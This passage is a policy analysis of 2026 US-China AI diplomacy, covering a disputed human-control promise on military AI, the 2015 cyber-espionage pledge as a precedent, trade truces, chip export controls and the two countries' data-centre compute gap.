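Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. Bessent described the main result on AI in a CNBC interview the next day. Lawder and Chiacu quoted him as saying the presidents had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". He later described an agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

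Bessent's descriptions are different promises. Suppose an admiral orders an attack by a thousand drones, and software then selects every target without further approval. This meets his last description because a human launched the operation, but it fails his first, which would require a human to take part in each decision the software makes. A defensive system that shoots down incoming missiles by itself would also fail the first description, and navies want such systems because people react too slowly.

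Bessent said the commitment had "nothing to do with competition". That is fairly convincing for major operations. Presidents and generals want to decide for themselves whether to start a war, so by promising to do so they give up about as little as they did with the nuclear pledge in Lima. Both governments would find that promise easy to keep, but it would also change less than a broader one. Bessent's claim is much less convincing for "any military decisions", because an army that waits for human approval of every shot may lose to one that doesn't.

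China's record of the meeting contains neither version. The Chinese government's website posted one account at 18:51 that evening, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In it, Xi called on the two countries to guard against the "safety risks" of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". About 45 minutes later, Xinhua published a fuller account with "security risks" in place of "safety risks". The Chinese word *anquan* covers both, so the change may be only a translator's revision. But in English, "safety" suggests accidents and loss of control, while "security" suggests hostile use, so someone reading only the English couldn't tell which Xi had stressed.

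Xi's remark about human control repeated nearly the same words he had used in Washington in September, before anyone had announced a promise on military AI, so it is not evidence of the new promise Bessent reported. After the Lima meeting, China's foreign ministry filled the gaps in its first account within hours, but China seems to have made no similar addition after Shenzhen.

The *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Trump, Xi and Russian President Vladimir Putin issued in Shenzhen the same day, was also an obvious place to write the promise down. The three leaders repeated an old formula, that nobody can win a nuclear war and nobody should ever fight one, and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They did not mention AI, or even repeat the Lima pledge on human control of nuclear weapons. This may be because Russia was not a party to that pledge.

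On 28 November, Udinmwen reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how the commitment would work. The White House had already published its fact sheet on the Asia trip, *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026).

The evidence doesn't settle whether Bessent accurately reported something Xi said in the meeting that Beijing preferred not to publish, or turned Xi's general remarks on human control into a more definite military promise than Xi intended. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* recounts that both governments had already declined to join a written declaration at an international summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, where the Chinese delegation promoted its own idea of "human-centered" military AI. That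 record is more consistent with an oral understanding between the two leaders than with a commitment Beijing would want others to quote back to it.

### Whether the dialogue met in November

Both September texts included a promise of another exchange on AI by the end of November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen, so a meeting on AI did take place in the literal sense. The Korea Times had thought the September wording probably referred to that meeting, and Bessent said in his speech on 10 November that Shenzhen would "advance" the dialogue.

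He had also raised expectations of more technical cooperation, telling the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two sides expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment "firmly in command". The presidents would have to leave that exchange to officials and engineers who can explain, for example, how they check whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, and what result would lead them to delay its release.

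Neither government appears to have announced a separate meeting of such people in November, and neither has published an agenda or a list of delegates. The presidents' conversation may have been the only exchange. If so, the governments technically kept the promise, but the dialogue left less of a public record than the single round in Geneva, for which both governments named their delegations. Officials could instead have met privately, which would be reasonable for early technical talks, but outsiders would then be unable to tell whether the dialogue was active or existed only in two fact sheets.

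### What Trump and Xi want

Trump's remarks on AI are mostly about winning. Days before the Washington summit, he told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). On the day of the summit, he posted that he wanted to keep AI "exactly where it is". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) took this as a sign that he still opposed guardrails. An agency report in ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) noted that he had repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. According to the same news reports, he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

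In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). But the next day he told a White House press conference that the United States and China could work together on safeguards for super intelligence. *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (Shen and Wang, 2026), in China's state-run Global Times, also quoted his updated slogan, "Whoever wins SI wins". He added that he would keep the limits on advanced chip exports, which his administration had tightened that week.

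These positions conflict less than they appear to, because neither an incident line nor an exchange of information on testing slows any American company. Cui Fan, an economist at the University of International Business and Economics in Beijing, told the Global Times that Washington seems to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That reading fits nearly everything Trump and Bessent have said. It also implies that Trump would not accept a promise to train models more slowly or to hold back a dangerous capability, because either would put that advantage at risk.

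Trump had domestic reasons to act on AI. ABC News described growing public concern about catastrophic risks before the summit. That same month, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI had also cut back his company's development. OpenAI called for governments and operators of critical infrastructure to set up secure channels for sharing information about threats. Altman was among the technology executives at the state dinner for Xi. A channel to Beijing let Trump respond to some of this concern without regulating anyone, though there is no direct evidence that he agreed to it for this reason.

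Xi's public position has been steadier. At the White House he said the two countries had "both the capability and responsibility to develop and manage AI for good" and to keep it under human control. In Shenzhen he repeated the point about human control. The two leaders had never before jointly addressed the warnings from Silicon Valley, according to The Business Times, and Xi sounded more open than Trump to setting boundaries.

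Xi could have several motives for these speeches. He may want to avoid an AI disaster, which would hurt China as much as the United States. Calling for safeguards also makes China look responsible while the American president is rejecting them, a benefit of the sort Tong Zhao saw in the Geneva talks. And a country that is behind in AI loses little by urging the leading country to be cautious. The phrase "human control" is also flexible, because a government that wants to supervise its AI companies closely for political reasons can use it as sincerely as one that fears losing control of AI.

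Beijing's behaviour in September is slightly more informative than the speeches. It accepted the incident channel even though Greer had refused to discuss export controls. This suggests that Beijing saw some value in the channel itself, or at least in good relations with Trump, who was offering tariff cuts on $30 billion of Chinese goods at the same summit. Beijing also gave up very little, because the channel places almost no specified obligations on China.

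Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have "both professed the value of AI for global competition". She thought this made it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. The 2026 record supports her view, since the two governments agreed to talk and to warn each other but neither announced that it would stop any activity.

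These understandings arguably fall short of a personal commitment by the two presidents to make advanced AI go well. Xi has at least stated that aim publicly more than once, though he has not committed to giving anything up for it. Bessent has done most of the work on the American side. He proposed the channel, explained the dialogue and announced the promise on military AI, while Trump approved the results and kept talking about victory. Trump's approval is valuable, and his remarks about joint safeguards in November were warmer than anything he had said in September. But if Bessent left the Treasury or lost Trump's confidence, it is not obvious who in Washington would keep the dialogue going. Sullivan played a similar part under Biden, and the talks stopped when he left.

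### What is left for Miami

The presidents plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the summit of the Group of 20 (G20) large economies in Miami in mid-December, where they will have much to discuss besides AI. Lawder and Chiacu reported that the tariff cuts and the fate of the trade truce would probably be left to that meeting, and Bessent said he was approaching it with "a very realistic point of view". Analysts interviewed by the Singapore broadcaster CNA for *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new chip curbs and the unfinished tariff deal to strain the improved relations.

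By 5 December neither government appeared to have announced any AI agreement for Miami. In Shenzhen, according to Xinhua, they had agreed to draw up an action plan for the overall relationship, which could include AI. If the governments named the offices at each end of the incident channel, outsiders could tell that it existed. Publishing one shared sentence on military AI, as they did for the dialogue in September, would show whether Xi agreed to what Bessent described and whether the promise covers "any military decisions" or only the major ones.

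## The 2015 Obama–Xi pledge on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi announced at the White House that neither government would hack companies to steal trade secrets for its own firms. China would have to give something up to keep this promise, whereas the Lima pledge nine years later required neither government to give up anything it wanted. Hacking is hard to observe, as is much AI work, but in this case outsiders had a count of break-ins. *Redline Drawn* (2016), a study by the American security company FireEye, covers those by suspected Chinese groups from early 2013 to spring 2016.

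### A promise that depends on motive

According to the White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015), neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" carried out "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". Both leaders also stated the promise at the same press conference, so nobody had to rely on one side's account, as with the 2026 promise on military AI. Xi's version, as the interpreter gave it, left out the condition about intent.

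That condition does not cover ordinary espionage. A Chinese agency could steal the plans of an American fighter for China's air force without breaking the promise, but it would break the promise if it used the same tools to steal the plans of an airliner for a Chinese manufacturer. The Diplomat's *Did the Obama-Xi Cyber Agreement Work* (2018) cites the scholar Herbert Lin's point that this careful distinction exempts a wide range of spying. Washington wanted to keep that freedom for its own intelligence agencies.

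The word "knowingly" left a second gap. In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama said Xi had told him that, with 1.3 billion people, he couldn't guarantee the behaviour of everyone on Chinese soil. Obama accepted this but asked Xi to show that the government wasn't sponsoring the hackers and would act against them when it learned of them.

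China was giving up more than the United States. Obama said the US government did not hack for commercial gain, so by his account it had nothing to stop doing. The Cipher Brief's *The U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* argued that the American distinction between commercial and other hacking was alien to Chinese leaders, because the state controls the most important parts of China's economy. China had never admitted to earlier theft, so officially its pledge did not require it to change its behavior either.

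### Indictments and the threat of sanctions

Washington had spent more than a year trying to deter the hacking. In May 2014 a grand jury in Pennsylvania indicted five officers of the Chinese army's Unit 61398 on 31 counts, over break-ins at five companies and a trade union. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Five Chinese Military Hackers for Cyber Espionage Against U.S. Corporations*, no one had charged a state actor with this type of hacking before. One officer allegedly stole Westinghouse's confidential designs for pipes in four nuclear plants it was building in China, while it was negotiating with a Chinese state-owned company. The same officer later allegedly stole emails from Westinghouse executives who dealt with the state-owned company. No court has tried the five, who were out of reach in China.

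Obama signed an order in April 2015 that let the government freeze the property of people behind serious cyberattacks. By the end of August, the press was reporting that officials were preparing sanctions against Chinese companies and individuals. On 16 September, the week before Xi was due in Washington, Obama called the theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*.

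The Council on Foreign Relations' *Top Five Cyber Policy Developments 2015* said the threat of sanctions "seemed to have worked", but asked whether Xi had made only a tactical move to save the summit from sanctions. Obama kept the threat in place. He told reporters that the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and that he had told Xi he would use sanctions for both past and future hacking.

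### The ministers and the hotline

The 2015 fact sheet was more practical than the AI texts of 2026. It named the ministries and agencies on each side that would take part in a new dialogue, which was to meet by the end of the year and twice a year after that. They would review how quickly and how well each government answered the other's requests for help with hacking cases. If a problem arose with a request, officials could raise it on a hotline.

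According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015), ministers at the first meeting agreed on what a request should contain and how quickly the other side should reply. They left the hotline's scope and procedures for later. The Chinese ministry involved reported that the line was running in August 2016, eleven months after the presidents promised it. Given that delay, it is not alarming that the AI incident channel had no announced opening ten weeks after the Washington summit.

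By the end of 2016 the dialogue had met three times, as planned. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016) lists a regular status report on individual cases and a proposal to exchange samples of malicious software. The Chinese government quoted its lead minister, Guo Shengkun, on the dialogue's "tangible results". But the meetings dealt mostly with crimes that both governments oppose, such as online fraud and child abuse images, so they were a poor test of the pledge on commercial hacking, which required China to give something up.

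### What FireEye counted

FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of operating in China or working for Chinese state interests. It never had decisive proof, so it relied on clues such as the language settings in the groups' software and the hours they worked. It found 262 compromises, which it defined as cases where a group got into a victim's network from outside. Of these, 182 affected organisations in the United States and 80 affected those in 25 other countries.

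The number of active compromises per month fell from 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 by May 2016, according to Segal (2016) in *The U.S.-China Cyber Espionage Deal One Year Later*. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the drop at 90 percent in two years. But the decline began in earnest in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The numbers dipped again just before Xi's visit, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this dip to avoid bad publicity.

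FireEye's monthly figures probably count every intrusion that was active that month, not just new break-ins. If the level stayed near 60 until mid-2014, the months up to then would add up to several times the study's total of 262. The figures could therefore have fallen because hackers broke in less often or because defenders removed them sooner.

FireEye could also see only part of the hacking. Its data came from breaches it investigated, networks it monitored and products its customers had installed. It had 3,100 customers in 67 countries, according to Weedon's (2015) *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. A small supplier that never hired a security company, or never noticed a theft, would probably not appear in this data. If FireEye's customers became harder to break into, hackers might have moved on to other companies. Data like this is better for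 showing whether hacking is rising or falling than for measuring how much there is.

The figures for the most recent months are the least reliable, because victims had three years to discover a break-in from 2013 but only weeks to discover one from May 2016. The end of the line is therefore probably too low. But late discovery can't easily explain a decline that was already visible from mid-2014. FireEye also had no obvious commercial reason to announce a decline in hacking, since it made its money by protecting companies from hackers. US intelligence officials largely agreed with its conclusions, according to *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds* (Sanger, 2016).

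FireEye's data showed that hacking had fallen, but not whether China was keeping its promise, because they did not show the hackers' motives. Between September 2015 and June 2016, 13 of the groups were still breaking into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan. Three of them got into four firms that make semiconductors or the chemicals for them, though FireEye saw no theft there. Another group collected files on navigation software at an American technology company, apparently to copy them out. Such software might help a Chinese company or the Chinese armed forces, and FireEye could not tell which without knowing who ended up using it. FireEye's head of threat intelligence, Laura Galante, made a similar point in Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016).

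### Why the intrusions fell

The pledge can't have started a decline that was already more than a year old, but it may have helped keep the numbers down afterwards. Segal notes that China made a similar deal with Britain a month later and accepted the same rule along with the other G20 countries in November 2015. Each repetition made it slightly more embarrassing for China to go back on the commitment.

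American pressure fits the timing of the decline better. The indictments came in May 2014, just before the decline began. The threat of sanctions came too late to have started the decline, but it probably explains why Xi was willing to make the promise when he did.

If Xi wanted army hackers to prepare for war, he also had reason to stop some of them from working for companies, whatever Washington thought. According to the 2014 indictment, Unit 61398 had assigned one of its officers to do programming for a state-owned company, including work on a "secret" database of intelligence on the steel industry. From 2012 Xi cracked down on parts of the government and army that used state resources for their own purposes. In February 2014 he took charge of a new central body on internet security, and at the end of 2015 he moved military cyber operations into a new branch as part of his reorganisation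 of the army.

The hackers may also have become more selective and harder to see. John Carlin, a senior US justice official, described the attacks as fewer but more focused and calculated. Dave Aitel, a former NSA official, said, "You don't have to hack EVERYTHING if you can hack ANYTHING". Some hackers may also have turned to other countries. Kaspersky, a Russian security firm, reported that Chinese hacking of Russia's defence, nuclear and aviation industries rose nearly threefold in the first seven months of 2016.

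FireEye found no coordinated change in the groups' methods. One group attacked chemical companies in three countries for two years without changing its tools. But this is weak evidence against the stealth explanation, because a group that hid well enough would not have been in FireEye's data.

These explanations are compatible, and FireEye treated the pledge as one point in a change that had been under way for years. Xi probably promised to stop something he was already cutting back for his own reasons, at a time when Washington had given him more to lose by continuing. That would explain why he found the promise easy to keep at first, but it would also mean the promise depended on those reasons still applying.

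### The lapse in 2018

The pledge survived the change of American president, at least formally. In October 2017 Trump's attorney general, Jeff Sessions, met Guo Shengkun, who had led the Chinese side since 2015. The U.S. Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China Law Enforcement and Cybersecurity Dialogue* (2017) records that both governments reaffirmed the hotline and the whole 2015 understanding, the latter almost word for word. But hacking now shared the agenda with deportations, drugs and fugitives, and the ministers were meeting less often. They hoped to meet again in 2018 but do not appear to have done so.

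By the time of that meeting, Trump's trade officials were already investigating China's treatment of American technology. In March 2018 they reported that China had kept using cyber intrusions to access American firms' commercial secrets, in violation of the 2015 agreement, according to Asia Times. The US trade representative's *Section 301 Investigation Fact Sheet* put the damage at $50 billion a year, but that figure covers all the practices the investigation found unfair, including forced technology transfer. In November the trade representative's office accused China of intensifying the attacks. IndustryWeek's *US Accuses China of Continuing IP Theft* said that administration hawks seemed to have timed this second report to strengthen their case before a G20 summit.

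Trade officials wanted grounds for tariffs, so they were not the most neutral judges of whether China had kept its word. But Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, also said that November that China was breaking the agreement. He said its behaviour had eroded over the previous year, which suggests that the pledge had held for a time, whereas the trade office described a theft campaign that had never stopped.

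The charges US prosecutors brought in December 2018 are stronger evidence that China broke the pledge than those they brought that October. In October, they charged Chinese intelligence officers and hackers with stealing designs for an airliner engine, but the alleged conspiracy ended in May 2015, before the pledge. In December, they accused two men of working with the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, to steal data from technology companies and other firms in a campaign that continued into 2018. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said this violated the 2015 commitment. The 2015 fact sheet had assigned that ministry, among others, to the dialogue on hacking. The ministry may have taken over some of the hacking that the army gave up.

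China's foreign ministry called the December charges fabricated and said China had never taken part in or supported the theft of trade secrets. In 2013, when the security company Mandiant, later bought by FireEye, blamed Unit 61398 for years of theft, a ministry spokesman had called such accusations "irresponsible and unprofessional". Since Beijing denied the hacking before and after the pledge, its denials do little to show when the hacking stopped or resumed.

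American officials reported the lapse before the first tariffs took effect, so the trade war didn't cause it. But the trade war did make the lapse harder to repair, because a threat deters cheating only if keeping the promise avoids the penalty. In 2015 Obama had threatened a penalty specifically for commercial hacking, and Xi could avoid it by curbing the hacking. Trump imposed the 2018 tariffs over a long list of grievances, so China could not have removed them by giving up hacking alone.

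### Where the pledge stands now

Neither government appears to have formally withdrawn the pledge, but it no longer seems to restrain anyone much. In March 2025 the US Justice Department charged 12 Chinese hackers and officials. Prosecutors said contractors broke into networks, sometimes on orders and sometimes on their own initiative, then sold what they found to Chinese security agencies. Using contractors makes it very hard to prove that a government "knowingly" supported a theft. In December 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, still listed Chinese economic espionage among its complaints in *Comments to USTR Section 301 China's Implementation of POA Commitments* (2025), which called for new tariffs and import controls.

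The pledge covers only commercial theft, so it does not apply to the Chinese operations that have worried Washington most in recent years. American officials say Chinese hackers have spied on calls through US telephone networks and hidden inside the computers of power and water companies, possibly to sabotage them in a war. Beijing denies this and accuses the United States of hacking China. The AI commitments that the two governments published in September 2026 do not mention the 2015 pledge.

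The 2015 pledge would only partly protect an AI company. The most valuable thing a hacker could steal from one is a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone with enough chips can use to run the model. Chinese intelligence would break the pledge if it stole an American model's weights for a Chinese company, but not if it stole them for the army, which could then pass them on. A rule against stealing frontier models for any purpose would remove that excuse, because the victim would only have to prove who did it. But Washington would then have to stop trying to steal Chinese models too, and in 2015 it insisted on keeping its freedom to spy.

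The 2015 pledge was also easier to monitor than most limits on AI would be. Hackers leave evidence on their victims' computers, so American companies could watch for violations without anyone inspecting a building in China. A Chinese laboratory that secretly trained a model larger than an agreement allowed would leave no such evidence in the United States.

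## Trade truces and chip export controls

Trade promises are even easier to check than promises about hacking, because customs officials record what crosses a border. They also affect AI directly. The US and Chinese officials who negotiate tariffs also run the AI dialogue, and one of their disputes is over the supply of AI chips.

### What China bought under Phase One

In January 2020, Trump signed the Phase One trade agreement with China. China promised to buy at least $200 billion more from the United States over two years than it would have at its 2017 pace, or $502.4 billion in all. Chad Bown, an economist at the Peterson Institute in Washington, tracked the purchases and put the final total at $288.8 billion, or 57 percent of the target (Bown 2022, *China Bought None Of The Extra $200 Billion Of US Exports*). That was $13.6 billion less than China would have bought at its 2017 pace.

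The pandemic began almost as soon as the deal was signed and ruined part of it. Travel had made up more than half of US services exports to China, and it fell by 90 percent in 2020. Services exports reached only 52 percent of their target, but it would be unfair to call that shortfall cheating.

The pandemic is a weaker excuse for the shortfall in goods. China's total goods imports were flat in 2020 and rose 31 percent in 2021. Yet over those two years China bought only 83 percent of the American farm goods it had promised to buy, 59 percent of the manufactured goods, and 37 percent of the energy.

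Some of the causes were American. Aircraft sales reached 18 percent of their target, after two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX. Some carmakers had already moved production for Chinese customers out of the United States to escape the 2018 tariffs. In the month of the signing, the American energy industry reportedly warned the Trump administration that it couldn't produce enough to meet the target. Bown told Semafor in May 2026 that the commitments had been "completely unrealistic".

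China fell far short of the target, but nobody could have met it. The shortfall is therefore poor evidence of whether China acted in good faith, and customs figures don't measure how hard it tried.

Both countries did keep another part of the bargain. In the 18 months before the deal, each had put new tariffs on more than half of its imports from the other. Neither imposed new ones in 2020 or 2021, according to The Diplomat's *Chad Bown* (2022). Holding back tariffs only required the governments to do nothing, but the purchases depended on thousands of companies, some of which had nothing to sell. Similarly, the Lima pledge on AI needs only the two presidents, but the incident channel also depends on what companies report.

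### The Busan truce

The trade war resumed when Trump returned to office in 2025. On 30 September the Commerce Department published a rule extending its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. Less than two weeks later, Beijing announced sweeping new controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in the magnets in electric motors and missiles. China refines most of the world's supply, so this was a serious threat.

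Trump and Xi agreed on a one-year truce when they met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October. China suspended the new rare-earth controls. Trump halved a tariff imposed over fentanyl, to 10 percent, and kept a larger set of increases on hold. The Commerce Department paused its ownership rule until 9 November 2026, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2025).

Each side also made a broader promise not to take steps that the other viewed as a major escalation, especially through controls on chips or rare earths. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute described this promise in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of short comments by specialists. The wording makes each government the judge of the other's behaviour. Beijing could see a breach in a step that Washington considers closing a loophole, and the promise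 includes no way to resolve the disagreement.

By September 2026 both governments were still keeping the truce, but American officials were not fully satisfied. Bessent said that China was meeting its commitment to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans but falling short on other farm products. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, the two sides were still working to return rare-earth shipments to "appropriate levels". China had suspended only its October 2025 controls. Its April 2025 licensing system stayed in place, so Chinese officials could slow shipments without formally ending the truce.

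The truce was due to expire on 10 November 2026. On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington, Bessent announced that it would last until 10 January 2027, according to *US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10* (2026). He said he had been exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things". The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) reported that Beijing welcomed the extension as creating space for talks. China Briefing's *Xi-Trump Meeting in Washington* (2026) called the clarity it gave companies important but short-lived.

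Two months is a very short time for an AI dialogue to depend on. The new deadline falls less than a month after the Miami summit, so officials there will discuss AI incidents while deciding whether to restart a trade war.

### What the chip controls restrict

A company needs tens of thousands of AI chips for weeks or months to train a frontier model. It then needs many more to run the finished model for customers and for its researchers' experiments. Efficient design can somewhat reduce the number of chips needed. Asia Times describes Chinese models that use only a small part of the model to answer each question. But companies with plenty of chips can use the same methods, so a shortage still means smaller models, fewer experiments or fewer users.

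Since October 2022, the United States has banned exports of Nvidia's best AI chips to China. It has also kept the Dutch company ASML from selling China its most advanced chipmaking machines since 2019, and some less advanced ones since 2023. The machine restrictions probably matter more in the long run, because they limit what Huawei and other Chinese companies can make themselves.

The main exception is the H200, an Nvidia chip a tier below the company's best. US officials used to presume they would refuse applications to sell such chips to China. Since the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect in January, they have judged each application on its merits. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the revision. The bureau measures a chip's processing power in TPP, which is the trillions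 of operations the chip does each second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. To qualify for this review, a chip must have a TPP below 21,000, and the H200's is about 15,800. The revision also limits how fast the chip can move data in and out of memory.

The seller must show that sales to China won't delay any American customer's order. For any given chip, it can ship China no more than half as many as it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test samples to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated. The Chinese buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

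Few H200s seem to have reached China, and this appears to be largely Beijing's choice. Lawder and Chiacu reported that Bessent spoke in November of a "paucity of orders". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute had written in the DigiChina collection that Beijing was delaying purchases while officials argued over whether the chips would deepen China's dependence on American technology. China's leading AI companies wanted the chips, but its security officials were suspicious of them.

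A Chinese company could also avoid importing chips by renting time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example, and training a model on them over the internet. US export controls were written for physical goods, so they did not clearly cover remote use. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department clarified that sellers need a licence to ship advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). But the guidance let legitimate data centres keep using the chips they already had (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

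The Commerce Department went much further with a new rule on 16 November. *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) describes its two main parts. Suppliers now need a licence for any data centre, in any country, that serves companies headquartered in China and provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power. Exporters also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, which Washington considers likely smuggling routes. US-headquartered companies are exempt from the second requirement if they report monthly.

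If the threshold is the sum of the chips' TPP, 12 million TPP is about 760 H200s, a tiny number for frontier training. According to its text, the rule is meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson (2026), *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers have 90 days to get a licence.

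### How far behind China's data centres are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, has compared Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, with the largest in the world (Cottier and Bye, 2026, *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*). The researchers used satellite images to count the cooling units on the roofs and worked out how much heat these could remove, which gave them the electricity the computers could use. They then estimated which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales.

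They estimated that Horinger has about as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, an older model that researchers use as a common unit. That is roughly 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. The estimate for Horinger could reasonably be anywhere from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or between about 3 and 12 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, if the figure for Colossus 2 is right.

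This compares two sites, not two countries. Two other Chinese data centres may match or slightly exceed Horinger, and a developer might be able to spread one training run across several sites. Horinger is also growing. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that it will reach 141,000 H100s by early 2028, still about an eighth of what Colossus 2 has now.

China has plenty of electricity. Its main shortage is good chips, and a particular bottleneck is the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable memory of this kind as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028, as Chinese factories expand. It also expects Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow over the same period, from nearly 3 times to 9 times. Multiplying the 2028 figures, Nvidia would produce about a hundred times as much computing power as Huawei.

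American exports could change this quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that selling China three million H200s in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029. Those chips would have about as much raw processing power as 37 Horingers.

### Containment, leverage and self-sufficiency

Chinese officials treat the controls as an attempt to hold their country back. The day after the November rule, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused Washington of suppressing China's high-tech industries and acting against the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion": Chinese foreign ministry* (2026). The commerce ministry said the rule departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according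 to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

This view is easier to understand if China mainly wants AI for its economy. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers wanted to put AI to use rather than aim for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly everything (Chan 2026). In that case, many of the chips blocked by rules meant to keep them from weapons laboratories would have gone to factories and hospitals.

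American supporters of the controls say that a lead gives the United States leverage and time to be careful. Bessent has called American laboratories' lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The argument about time makes sense in principle, because a laboratory that is a year ahead can test for three extra months and still be ahead. But somebody has to decide to use the lead that way. Some American companies did slow down in September 2026, while Trump kept talking about winning.

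The US lead in models is also much smaller than its lead in data centres. Chinese companies released cheap models in 2026 that could match OpenAI's and Anthropic's on key benchmarks, according to Asia Times. A country can be far behind in computing power but only months behind in model capabilities, so the leader has less time for caution than satellite images of the data centres suggest.

Washington has largely not used this leverage. Export controls give it bargaining power only if it is willing to relax them in exchange for sufficient concessions, and in September it kept them out of the talks altogether. That may have been right, but Washington can't count on the controls to win concessions while refusing to discuss them.

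Critics say the controls push China to build its own chip industry, after which Washington will have no leverage. Triolo argues that both countries have used supply chains as weapons too much, since each new control invites retaliation. There is some evidence that controls have helped Huawei find customers. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reported that the company had put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't make enough for buyers at home. With Nvidia largely shut out, those buyers have few alternatives.

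Relaxing the controls now would not necessarily reverse China's push for chip self-sufficiency. When Washington offered H200s, Beijing hesitated to buy them because it wanted Chinese chips to succeed. Beijing probably adopted that goal because of the controls, but it is unlikely to abandon it because licensing policy changes. Beijing may also fail to achieve self-sufficiency. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not to catch up with Nvidia, because export controls constrain its most important ways of expanding.

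The critics also claim that the controls weaken China's reasons to accept limits on AI. Chen Xia, a Chinese columnist quoted by Asia Times, argues that Washington wants global rules that would lock other countries into permanent disadvantage. Whether a limit would do that depends on its form. A freeze at today's levels would preserve the American lead, so Beijing would have good reason to refuse it. But if the two governments agreed that no data centre could grow beyond Colossus 2, the limit would at first restrain mainly American companies, because Horinger would probably not get near it for years. The compute gap might therefore make such a ceiling more attractive to Beijing than to Washington.

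### Whether to trade chips for safety

Washington rejected a "chips for safety" deal in 2024, and Singer, of the Carnegie Endowment, wrote in May 2026 that it should reject such a deal again. He also thinks a grand bargain to wind down the whole AI competition is "neither realistic nor desirable".

Singer says little directly about why. His reason seems to come from his alternative proposal, a narrow conversation about testing models for extreme risks. Chinese laboratories now test for these risks themselves, so in his view both governments can see that managing them is in their own interest. If so, Washington doesn't need to offer China anything in return for taking part. Beijing agreed to the incident channel in September without getting any chips for it, which supports him up to a point. But China gives up little by sharing test methods and warning of accidents, and his argument is much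 less informative about promises that would require a real sacrifice, such as training its models more slowly.

For those, the timing of the payment is crucial, because chips already delivered would still help China if it broke its promise.

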